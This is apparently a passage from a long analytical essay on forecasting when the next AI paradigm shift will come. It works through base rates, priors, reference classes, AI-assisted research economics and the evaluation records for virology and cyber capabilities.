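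This way of writing the rule also shows that Alexander's nine-year figure is based only on the quiet years since 2017. If the multilayer perceptron and deep learning were advances at least as large as the transformer, there have been three such advances in the 76 years since 1950. With the same uniform prior, the chance of another within three years is then 14%, compared with 25% from Lindy's rule. Most of the difference comes from the 43 quiet years before 2010.

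The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the rule on similar grounds in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*. He discusses theatre productions, whose survival depends on several known time scales: how soon the first reviews appear, how long a producer will back a losing show, and when the star tires of the part. A show that outlasts these still faces changes of taste over decades. He argues that a forecaster can and should build such time scales into the prior. In AI, the obvious ones are the gaps between earlier shifts, and using them means counting events across the whole list.

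### Counting the whole list

If shifts follow a Poisson process with a known rate, the chance of at least one within a given time is

1 − exp(−rate × years).

The list has three further advances in the 16 years since 2010, a rate of 0.19 a year. At that rate, we would expect 0.56 shifts over three years, with a 43% chance of at least one. The list has five further advances in the 76 years since 1950, or 0.066 a year, which gives an 18% chance of at least one over three years.

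These figures treat the rate as if three or five events were enough to measure it exactly. A forecaster can allow for her uncertainty with a prior. One common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. After *S* events in *T* years, the chance of none in the next *t* years is then

(*T*/(*T* + *t*))^(*S* + ½).

For the record since 2010, the chance of no shift is (16/19)^3.5, or 55%, so the chance of a shift is 45%. The uniform prior has an exponent of *S* + 1 and gives a 50% chance of a shift, while the 1/λ prior has an exponent of *S* and gives 40%.

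The prior matters less as the number of events grows. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using the dates of the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 62% and the ordinary form of Laplace's rule, an older formula for such estimates, gave 76%. With fourteen dates going back to 1906, the estimates were 56% and about 60%, respectively. The number of paradigm shifts in AI's record is closer to three than to fourteen, so the prior matters more in estimating their base rate.

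Sevilla and Erdil also explain how to count when the record begins with an event. Deep learning should not count as one of the shifts since 2010, because the forecaster chose 2010 as the starting date because deep learning arrived then. The record was certain to include deep learning, so including it provides no information about how often shifts occur. Counting it would raise the estimate from 43% to 53%.

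### Where the record starts

Nothing in the mathematics says where the record should start, yet this choice has a larger effect than the prior:

| Record starts | Later advances | Years to 2026 | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5 | 76 | 18% |
| 1967 | 4 | 59 | 18% |
| 2010 | 3 | 16 | 43% |
| 2017 | 2 | 9 | 49% |
| 2022 | 1 | 4 | 53% |

A starting date of 1990, when nothing on the list happened, gives four advances in 36 years and a chance of 28%.

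For much of the period before 2010, few people worked on neural networks, and computers were too slow to show whether an idea worked at scale. A forecaster who expects research conditions in the next few years to resemble those since 2010 should count only the shifts since then. But there have been three, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. A standard 90% interval for the chance of another shift within three years is 14% to 77%, compared with 7% to 34% using all five shifts since 1950. The intervals overlap, so part of the difference between the 18% and 43% estimates could be luck.

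### Which events belong on the list

Alexander's list leaves out backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust each number in a network with many layers. Researchers had found it by the 1970s, and it became widely known in 1986. Deep learning would be impossible without it or something similar. Adding it raises the long-run chance from 18% to 21% but doesn't change the chance based on the record since 2010. Other people might add the LSTM in 1997, and GPT-3 in 2020, which showed that a large pretrained model could do new tasks after seeing a few examples. With all three additions, the chance is 27% based on the record since 1950 and 53% based on the record since 2010.

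The list could also be shorter. If a paradigm shift has to change what developers gain from added compute or data, training on human feedback is a doubtful entry, since its main effect was to make models more helpful and easier to use. Without it, the two chances fall to 15% and 31%.

How large an advance must be to count matters even more. Lindy's rule uses only the time since the last advance that was large enough. If every advance on the original list counts, the last was in 2024 and the rule gives a 60% chance of another within three years. The chance falls to 25% for an advance as large as the transformer and 16% for one as large as deep learning. Using efficiency estimates to choose the advances would produce a different list. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, the transformer accounted for most of the measured gain up to 2023, and the second-largest contribution came from the Chinchilla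 correction to how developers divide compute, which Alexander does not mention.

All these choices are versions of the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and there is no rule for choosing among them. An insurer gets a different accident rate for a driver depending on whether it groups her with all drivers, drivers her age or people who drive her model of car. The insurer can at least check which classes predict best, because it has thousands of claims.

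*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the same difficulty for Lindy's rule, which is how to define the thing whose age we are counting. Bathing machines, roofed wooden carts that people rolled to the beach, might count as one technology that disappeared or as an early form of the beach hut. Similarly, a forecaster could say that the transformer has lasted nine years, or that it is one version of deep learning, which has lasted sixteen.

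The list is also biased, whatever starting date is chosen. Alexander looked for steps that led to present language models, so he left out approaches that once dominated AI but led elsewhere, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed hand-written rules. If the next shift comes from a different branch of research, a rate based on this branch alone may be too low. The rate may also be too high, because someone looking back from 2026 can easily overrate the most recent steps. A historian in 2050 might treat human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning as two details of a single change.

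Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about an even broader reference class. One wanted AI forecasters to compare themselves with the many people who had wrongly predicted that a technology would arrive by a certain year. Another replied that most of those forecasts, such as the ones for fusion power, were based on hope, whereas AI has a series of measured improvements. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust a confident date, but they are weaker evidence about how often paradigm shifts occur, because they show what people predicted rather than what researchers found.

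### Is the rate rising?

The gaps between shifts since 2010 were seven, five and two years, which is only weak evidence of acceleration. Three different gaps can come in six orders, and at a steady rate each order is equally likely, so they would come in shrinking order by chance one time in six.

The full list seems to offer better evidence of a rising rate, but that evidence depends on how two doubtful entries are treated. The average date of the five advances after 1950 is 2008. If five events were scattered at random between 1950 and 2026, their average would be that late only about one time in fifty, which would normally be a fairly strong sign that the rate is rising. With backpropagation added and human feedback removed, the average date is about 2001, and an average that late would occur by chance about one time in ten.

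Even if the rate has risen, the dates are very weak evidence of how fast. Suppose the rate doubled in 2018, halfway through the period since 2010. There was one shift in the first half and two in the second. Given three shifts in total, the chance of that split is 44% if the rate doubled and 38% if it stayed the same, so the evidence favours doubling by less than 1.2 to 1. A forecaster would need about fifty shifts to detect a doubling reliably, which would take more than 250 years at the present rate.

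She therefore has to decide on other grounds whether to assume a steady rate. Alexander expects advances to come faster than Lindy's rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. Alexander therefore treats the rule's answer as an upper limit on the wait.

### Davidson's priors for AGI

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to AGI five years before Alexander's essay, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability they should give in 2021 to AGI by 2036.

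One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the fraction of successes. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance within sixteen years. Lindy's rule also gives 20%, since it puts the chance of another sixteen years without AGI at 64/(64 + 16), or 80%.

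Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the rule starts with an absurdly high probability of AGI. Before any research had taken place, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on how much time counts as one attempt. It is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. Davidson's later note, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, also says the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

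His remedy is to choose the starting probability from evidence about other projects. He considered four reference classes:

- ambitious technologies that a serious field of science was trying to build
- technologies that researchers are now trying to build and that might transform society
- past technologies that transformed work and society
- notable mathematical conjectures

He listed eleven examples of the first class, with a median completion time of 75 years. He put the chance for the first year of AI research between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

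In effect, this replaces Laplace's one imaginary failure with 299. The chance of no AGI between 2020 and 2036 becomes (299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16), or 96%, so the chance of success is 4%. The 64 years of actual failure lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. Anyone who gives a much lower probability must have thought from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

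Counting attempts in years ignores how fast the field is growing. Davidson therefore also tried defining an attempt as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest system. He expected both to grow quickly, which meant many more attempts before 2036. The central estimate rose to 8% with research and 15% with compute. After he combined all three definitions and allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, his overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

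Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the work, notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. Davidson agrees, and he calls all his arguments for the starting probability fairly weak. He thinks people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

An empiricist in the tradition of David Hume would object to the whole calculation, because Hume held that we learn about causes only from experience, and nobody has experience of AGI being built. Davidson's isolated observer also knows nothing about what AI systems can do, which is surely the most useful evidence available. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the prior "useless" and denied that AI research had a clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability.

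Davidson has a good reply about the first trial. He chooses its probability to fit a longer period, for example so that a project has a 10% chance of success in its first twenty years. Dividing those years into months changes the number of trials and the chance for each, but hardly changes the forecast. He also compares his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that early success is nearly impossible. After a few decades, the two models agree to within a factor of two.

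The objection about experience is only partly fair. The reference classes are records of what happened to other projects, and Hume thought people learn from similar cases. Davidson also intends the result as a starting point, to be updated with evidence about how close AGI is. He lists the absence of that evidence as a weakness, and says it makes the near-term probabilities too high because the systems of 2021 were far from AGI. The criticism is right that the 8% should count for little once better evidence exists. Five years of measured progress since 2021 are much more informative than the choice of reference class.

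Paradigm shifts suit the method better than AGI does, because they have already happened several times. A forecaster can combine the AI record with a guess made before looking at it. If she guesses that a field has one shift every 25 years, she can add one imaginary shift and 25 imaginary years to the record. The chance of a shift within three years is then 25% using the record since 2010 and 16% using the record since 1950. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from 25 percentage points to nine, but most of that agreement comes from her guess, because its 25 imaginary years outnumber the sixteen real years since 2010. Inventions in other fields also bunch together somewhat more than a constant rate predicts, which would justify a wider range.

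### Testing a base rate

A forecaster can test a method on past periods by counting only the advances that came before each one. For the five three-year periods from the start of 2011 to the end of 2025, rates calculated from Alexander's list since 1950 give chances of an advance between 9% and 15%, with an average of 11%. Three of the five periods contained an advance, so these forecasts would have been worse than giving 50% each time. Using only the record since 2010, with a uniform prior, gives chances between 30% and 75%. These forecasts are better, but still slightly worse than giving 50% each time.

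This isn't a real test, because Alexander chose the events in 2026. Somebody making the list in 2016 might have included methods that later proved unimportant, and would have had no reason to start in 2010. Rosenberg's standard requires forecasts made before the event.

Users of the prediction market Manifold have bet play money on *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* At one point the odds were 10% for the first half of 2025, 22% for the second half, 42% for 2026, 22% for 2027 and 5% for later. Taken at face value, these odds imply about a 95% chance of a new paradigm in the three years from 2025 to 2027. The rate of paradigm shifts since 2010 would have implied about 45%. Shifts would have to arrive about once a year for the chance to reach 95%.

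The market probably used an easier standard. It required "a significant advance" that was different in some way. Its examples were a nearly unlimited context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a programming interface for autonomous agents, neither of which has to involve a new training method. The coding agents that several companies released in 2025 might already qualify. In the comments on Manifold, one user asked whether a model that learned across text, images and sound would count, and another was unsure whether a large reduction in false statements would. The market's description calls the question "fuzzy", and Manifold decides the answer.

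The odds are also weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed, because the market appears to have had only three traders. It is due to close in 2028, so there may be no result to score a base rate against for some time.

Questions with much clearer rules can be too narrow. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires a model by the end of 2026 that differs meaningfully from a transformer, is much better in some important way and is about as good at most other tasks. Traders gave this a 39% chance. o1 would not have qualified, because its developers changed the training but kept the transformer.

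Questions about a single method are even clearer. Diffusion language models start with noise or blanks and refine a whole passage over several steps, while ordinary models write one word after another. Orrery's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027?* shows a contract on the betting site Polymarket priced at 5 cents in May 2026, which implies a chance of roughly 5%. The contract pays out if such a model reaches the top of a named public leaderboard, even in a tie, according to Accrue's *Will a dLLM be the top AI model before 2027*. That result is easy to check, but the contract only covers one possible shift, and there are many other candidates. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes LeCun's plan for systems that predict an abstract summary of what they see, without reproducing every word or pixel. Even if each candidate has a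 small chance, the chance that at least one succeeds can be large.

A good question for scoring a base rate would define what counts as a shift without specifying the new method. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2029, at least three leading developers will have released models that use a kind of training none of them used in 2026, and published results showing that scores rise with the compute spent on it. Named judges could decide doubtful cases. Forecasters would have to agree on these rules before giving their probabilities.

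The answer to one such question would still be weak evidence. A shift within the three years would favour the 43% forecast over the 18% one by 2.4 to 1. If none came, that would favour the 18% forecast by about 1.4 to 1. Over fifteen years, the higher rate implies about three shifts and the lower rate about one, but exactly two shifts would favour the higher rate by only 1.3 to 1.

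## What could make the next shift come sooner or later than the base rate says?

A base rate calculated from the dates of past events leaves out their causes. An insurer that knows the government has just cut speed limits can lower its accident forecast before claims fall. AI paradigm shifts also have causes. Researchers have to think of methods, test them and find out which ones work at scale. How often they succeed depends on how many people or machines do this work, how hard the remaining ideas are to find and how much compute the tests need, and all of these are changing.

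### More researchers, harder ideas

Economists often describe progress as research effort multiplied by research productivity, the progress each researcher adds. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found effort rising and productivity falling in every industry, product and group of firms it examined. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the time of the study as in the early 1970s, so productivity fell about 18-fold, or 6–7% a year.

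Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this result alongside complementary evidence from other papers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists the objections to it: ideas may be getting easier to produce, the measurements may be flawed, or discoveries may have become less disruptive while research stayed equally efficient.

Bloom and colleagues measure productivity by percentage growth, so a researcher who adds the same number of transistors every year looks less productive each time. A count of paradigm shifts is not a percentage, so the 6–7% decline can't be subtracted from it directly. But the chip industry does show that progress can stay steady while a large rise in the number of researchers offsets a large fall in their productivity. Alexander expects advances to come faster than Lindy's rule implies because the number of AI researchers has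 grown, but this argument leaves out the possibility that ideas have become harder to find.

For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares how fast effort and results have grown. It assumes that the efficiency of training methods has tripled each year and that research effort, including the compute for experiments, has roughly tripled too. Each doubling of effort has therefore gone with about a doubling of efficiency. If effort now stopped growing, efficiency in the simplest version of the model would rise by the same amount each year instead of tripling. After three years it would be 4.3 times as high instead of 27 times. The present pace therefore depends on companies continuing to expand their research very quickly.

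Economists are unsure whether AI could supply that expansion. If AI systems could do all the research, better methods would let a company run more of them on the same chips. Progress would then speed up by itself if doubling the research effort more than doubled efficiency, and slow down if efficiency less than doubled. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring such returns, found that the returns may be high enough for progress to speed up, though the evidence is imperfect and mixed.

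Adding researchers also helps less than proportionally, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a hundred times the research effort over one year would make research only about 30 times faster. By the same formula, doubling the effort would make it about 1.7 times faster.

### How much a changing rate alters the forecast

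The record since 2010 gives three shifts in sixteen years, or 0.19 a year. If the rate starts at *r* and grows continuously at *g* a year, the expected number of shifts in *t* years is

*r*(e^(*gt*) − 1)/*g*,

which takes the place of rate × years in the formula for a steady rate. Growth or decline of 20% a year gives these results:

| Rate | Chance of a shift within three years | Expected shifts in ten years |
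|---|---|---|
| Rising 20% a year | 54% | 6.0 |
| Steady | 43% | 1.9 |
| Falling 20% a year | 34% | 0.8 |

Over three years, the direction of the trend affects the estimate less than the choice of starting date, which moved it from 18% to 43%. Over ten years, the trend's direction matters a great deal. If the rate kept falling by 20% a year forever, we would expect fewer than one further shift in total, with a 39% chance of never seeing another.

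The rate could also rise much faster than 20%. If it tripled each year along with research effort, another shift within three years would be almost certain. The short record since o1 is mild evidence against this. A rate that started at 0.19 in late 2024 and tripled each year would have given about a 75% chance of another shift by now, but Alexander's list has none after 2024.

### Does finding ideas take more compute?

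Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop new methods. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in pretraining their open models, then added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. For the innovations that needed a significant amount, the total grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually.

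Yet many of the ideas took little computation to develop. The inventors of the transformer trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than companies used to train their best models in 2025.

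These figures leave out failed experiments, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. They are therefore a better guide to the cost of having an idea than to the cost of learning whether it works at scale. DeepSeek's small maths model, for example, could not show whether an idea would work in a much larger one.

Whitfill and Wu studied whether extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. When the price of compute relative to labour fell by 1%, the ratio of compute to staff rose by about 2.6%. Economists read a figure above 1 as a sign that two inputs can replace each other. By this estimate, a company short of compute could get by with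 more or better researchers, who would choose their experiments more carefully.

But perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. As models have grown, the cost of such experiments has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the figure fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio could badly distort the results, but only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

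Both results may be right about different stages of research. Researchers can often find a method using only a few chips, but they can't know that it works at scale without a large experiment, and a paradigm shift requires knowing that. If so, slower growth in compute would delay shifts even if researchers kept having ideas.

Shortages of electricity or money, or local opposition, could slow growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that opponents got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Barnett thinks scarcity of compute might also steer researchers towards ideas that need less of it.

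### AI systems that do AI research

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the most relevant leading indicator of sudden jumps in ability is how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote their code and documents themselves until 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

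The companies' figures for 2026 show very rapid growth in use. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

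These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much faster the research goes. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many improvements. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about four times, which is very likely an overestimate according to the paper, and technical workers in a METR survey said 1.4 to 2 times. These self-reports are weak evidence. In a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, AI tools reduced software developers' productivity.

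The paper then estimates whether AI is already useful enough for progress to keep accelerating without any added staff or compute. The calculation has three parts:

1. Doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of training methods, as described above, so the return to research is 1.
2. Each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, the best models gain about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
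3. Better models make research more productive, by an unknown percentage per point.

Progress can sustain its own acceleration only if the product of the three exceeds 1, so the unknown percentage must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, below the required 15%.

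This margin is uncertain because it depends on how fast methods improve and research effort grows. The same paper lists an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But if research effort has recently grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher. According to the paper, the gain per point is also probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

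A note in METR (2026) by two of its co-authors describes the effect of better models on the rate of progress in methods as the most uncertain link, and says the evidence can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a 2025 METR pilot study that asked about something similar, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (which combines more compute with better methods) would triple by 2029.

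METR found that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had doubled. If the rate of paradigm shifts had doubled too, the chance of one within three years would be 68% instead of 43%. But a company can improve its models twice as fast by getting more out of existing methods.

### New ideas, or faster work on known ones?

Most sceptics accept that AI agents contribute to research but think they do the easy part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot saves a lot of time at first and then runs out of apples it can reach. Several prominent researchers have also remarked that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this view so far. The Decoder reported that AI agents had made only small contributions to it, although METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to try.

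Progress on the easy part also matters less and less if the hard part stays the same. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further gains on the cheaper process hardly change it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", a burst of progress that then stalls. It predicts that AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

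A better model can also take over more of the process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI does more research for the same compute, and the share of tasks only people can do shrinks. If new ideas are among those tasks, a million fast agents will mostly wait for people to supply them. Counts of code don't measure how quickly that share is shrinking, which a forecaster would want to know.

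*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) says it remains unproven whether AI can produce paradigm shifts in science, but it also gives the best reason to think AI might. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. The result combined existing concepts in a new way, as many technical ideas in AI have, but it was in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without building anything.

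*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* describes an argument by Kapoor and Narayanan that scientists publish vastly more than they did a century ago while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat, and that AI will probably widen the gap between the two. If the argument also holds for AI research, a forecaster who saw ten times as many papers should not expect ten times as many shifts.

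How much AI assistance speeds up the next shift depends on what is holding it up. Before o1, researchers lacked evidence that a published method worked on large models, and agents that write code and run experiments shorten that kind of delay. If the next shift also depends on a method that someone has already described, AI assistance should bring it forward, provided there is enough compute for the tests. We can't tell much from today's evidence about how much AI will help if the shift needs a concept that no one has yet.

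### Can anyone tell which ideas will work?

Choosing what to test matters because most ideas fail. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and tries to improve on it. The system generated about ten ideas for each paper, and only one worked. The report also cites another project in which 21 of roughly 5,000 AI-generated ideas led to real innovations.

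A method for spotting bad ideas in advance would therefore save a lot of compute. If one idea in ten works, and a researcher could discard half of the failures before testing them while keeping every success, she would need an average of 5.5 tests per success instead of ten. She would get almost twice as many successes from the same compute, even if her ideas were no better.

Evidence that AI has this kind of judgement is thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a study by Si and colleagues in which expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but the reviewers might have rated ideas that fail just as highly. Trehan and Chopra, also cited there, found AI weak at choosing ideas and at carrying them out.

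Anthropic ran the most relevant test, comparing its models with its own researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests progress, although Anthropic was testing its own product. Choosing a good next step in a project is also easier than seeing that an unpopular method will work when somebody spends a thousand times more on it. In a stronger test, models and experts would predict the results of experiments that nobody had run yet, including some very large ones.

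### Today's candidates

A forecaster can also ignore the historical rate and look at the methods people are working on now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, says there is fairly broad agreement that the current paradigm can't reach human-level AGI as it stands, and lists several missing ingredients.

One missing ingredient is continual learning. Developers stop adjusting a model's internal numbers when training ends, so the model doesn't get better at a job by doing it, as a new employee would. Continual learning is hard because a network trained on new material tends to lose what it learned before. Another missing ingredient is a much larger working memory. A transformer relates each word to every other, and doubling a text's length quadruples that work. Newer designs such as Mamba need only twice as much work for a text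 twice as long.

World models are a third candidate. A system with a world model can predict how its surroundings will change and use those predictions to test plans before acting. LeCun is the best-known backer of world models, and his planned systems are one version of the idea. The DeepMind report treats world models as a major direction for research on agents.

Genewein and colleagues call these improvements "evolutions" of the present paradigm, because large groups already work on them with the best models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures, or networks of artificial neurons that send brief pulses as brain cells do. They write that predicting such shifts is "near impossible". Their definition is much stricter than the loose one, which fits o1 and could easily fit continual learning. Their pessimism therefore applies to the most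 radical changes, and they are willing to name less radical ones.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects the decisive step to come from algorithms closer to the brain's own. The brain proves that a system can keep learning throughout its life on very little energy. But people have known about brains for a long time, and we can't tell from this proof how soon anyone will find a method.

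There are fewer predictions of when the next shift will come than of what it will be. Some sceptics of language models expect present methods to stall before they produce systems that can work independently for long, but still think people will find the missing insights in five to fifteen years. They base this range on a rough sense of how many ideas are missing and how big each one is, which nobody can know before having the ideas. Others think a breakthrough is more likely before about 2030 than in the years after, because spending on compute can't keep growing at its present pace for much longer. This second argument is better because it depends on budgets and chip production, which forecasters can estimate. It also implies that the rate of breakthroughs will rise for a few years and then fall.

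A forecaster can turn a list of candidate methods into a probability. Suppose she gives each of four candidates a 10% chance of bringing about a shift within three years, and adds 15% for methods not on her list. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one shift is 44%, close to the base rate since 2010. With 5% for each candidate it is 31%, and with 20% it is 65%. The candidates also compete for the same chips and researchers and face some of the same obstacles. If they tend to fail together, the chance is lower than these figures. The list improves on the base rate only if she has evidence about individual methods, such as small experiments in which the gains keep growing as researchers add compute.

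The state of the current method also bears on when the next shift will come. Genewein and colleagues, much like Alexander, expect true paradigm shifts to come when developers hit a ceiling with the current paradigm. They also report that over the past year the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning, have started to use as much compute as pretraining, and then more, so the cheap increases that followed o1 are over. If scores on Epoch's index began to flatten, a forecaster who only extended trends would lower her estimate of future abilities, but she would also have some reason to think a shift more likely.

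## How can a forecast of dangerous capabilities allow for a shift with no date?

General measures such as Epoch's index show how shifts affect AI as a whole, but a developer deciding when to build safeguards needs a forecast of a particular dangerous ability. Useful records exist for two such abilities, helping people work with viruses and breaking into computer systems. Both improved faster than expected, though it is less clear that a new training method was the reason.

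### Viruses

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes a failed experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists wrote the questions from their own experience, and SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Virologists who took the parts of the test closest to their specialities scored 22.1% on average.

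For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median answer was after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, so most of the forecasters were more than five years too late. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

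Although o3 is a reasoning model, models without reasoning training had already overtaken most individual virologists. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and that October a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than 75% of them, compared with 94% for o3. SecureBio concludes that reasoning models did not give AI its edge over the experts. It suspects that the models had learned the consensus of many specialists from their training text, which would make the result mainly a product of pretraining.

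Matching the best team is harder than beating the median virologist, so reasoning training may have supplied the last part of the gain. To find out how much, somebody would have to compare o3 with the same model before its reasoning training. But much of the forecasters' error probably came from not knowing how good existing models were. The results surprised SecureBio too. Earlier testing would have corrected that error, but an allowance for future ideas would not have.

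Forecasters made the opposite mistake on a more practical question. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, or about four people and five. Virologists made the worst forecasts, with medians of 40% for the AI group and 30% for the other.

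Answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out, and a developer's threshold may depend more on the ability to carry it out. If a forecaster had responded to the virology test by moving every predicted date five years earlier, their forecast for the trial would have been even less accurate. The trial used models from 2025, though, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with today's models.

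### Computer systems

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, much as METR tests them on software work. Its main measure is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and the UK government used a similar figure when it announced the institute's first trends report. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute revised its estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

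The revision greatly changes how long a developer has to prepare. AISI estimated a task length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that needs safeguards by the time a model can manage eight-hour tasks, almost five doublings away, would have 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. In fact, less than a year after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt.

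Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the first surprise, because AISI's faster trend starts with the first reasoning models. But AISI does not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of other improvements. Its estimate of the doubling time is also rough, since it relies on a small number of models and on expert guesses for the length of many tasks. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, still well short of eight months, so no single model explains the revision.

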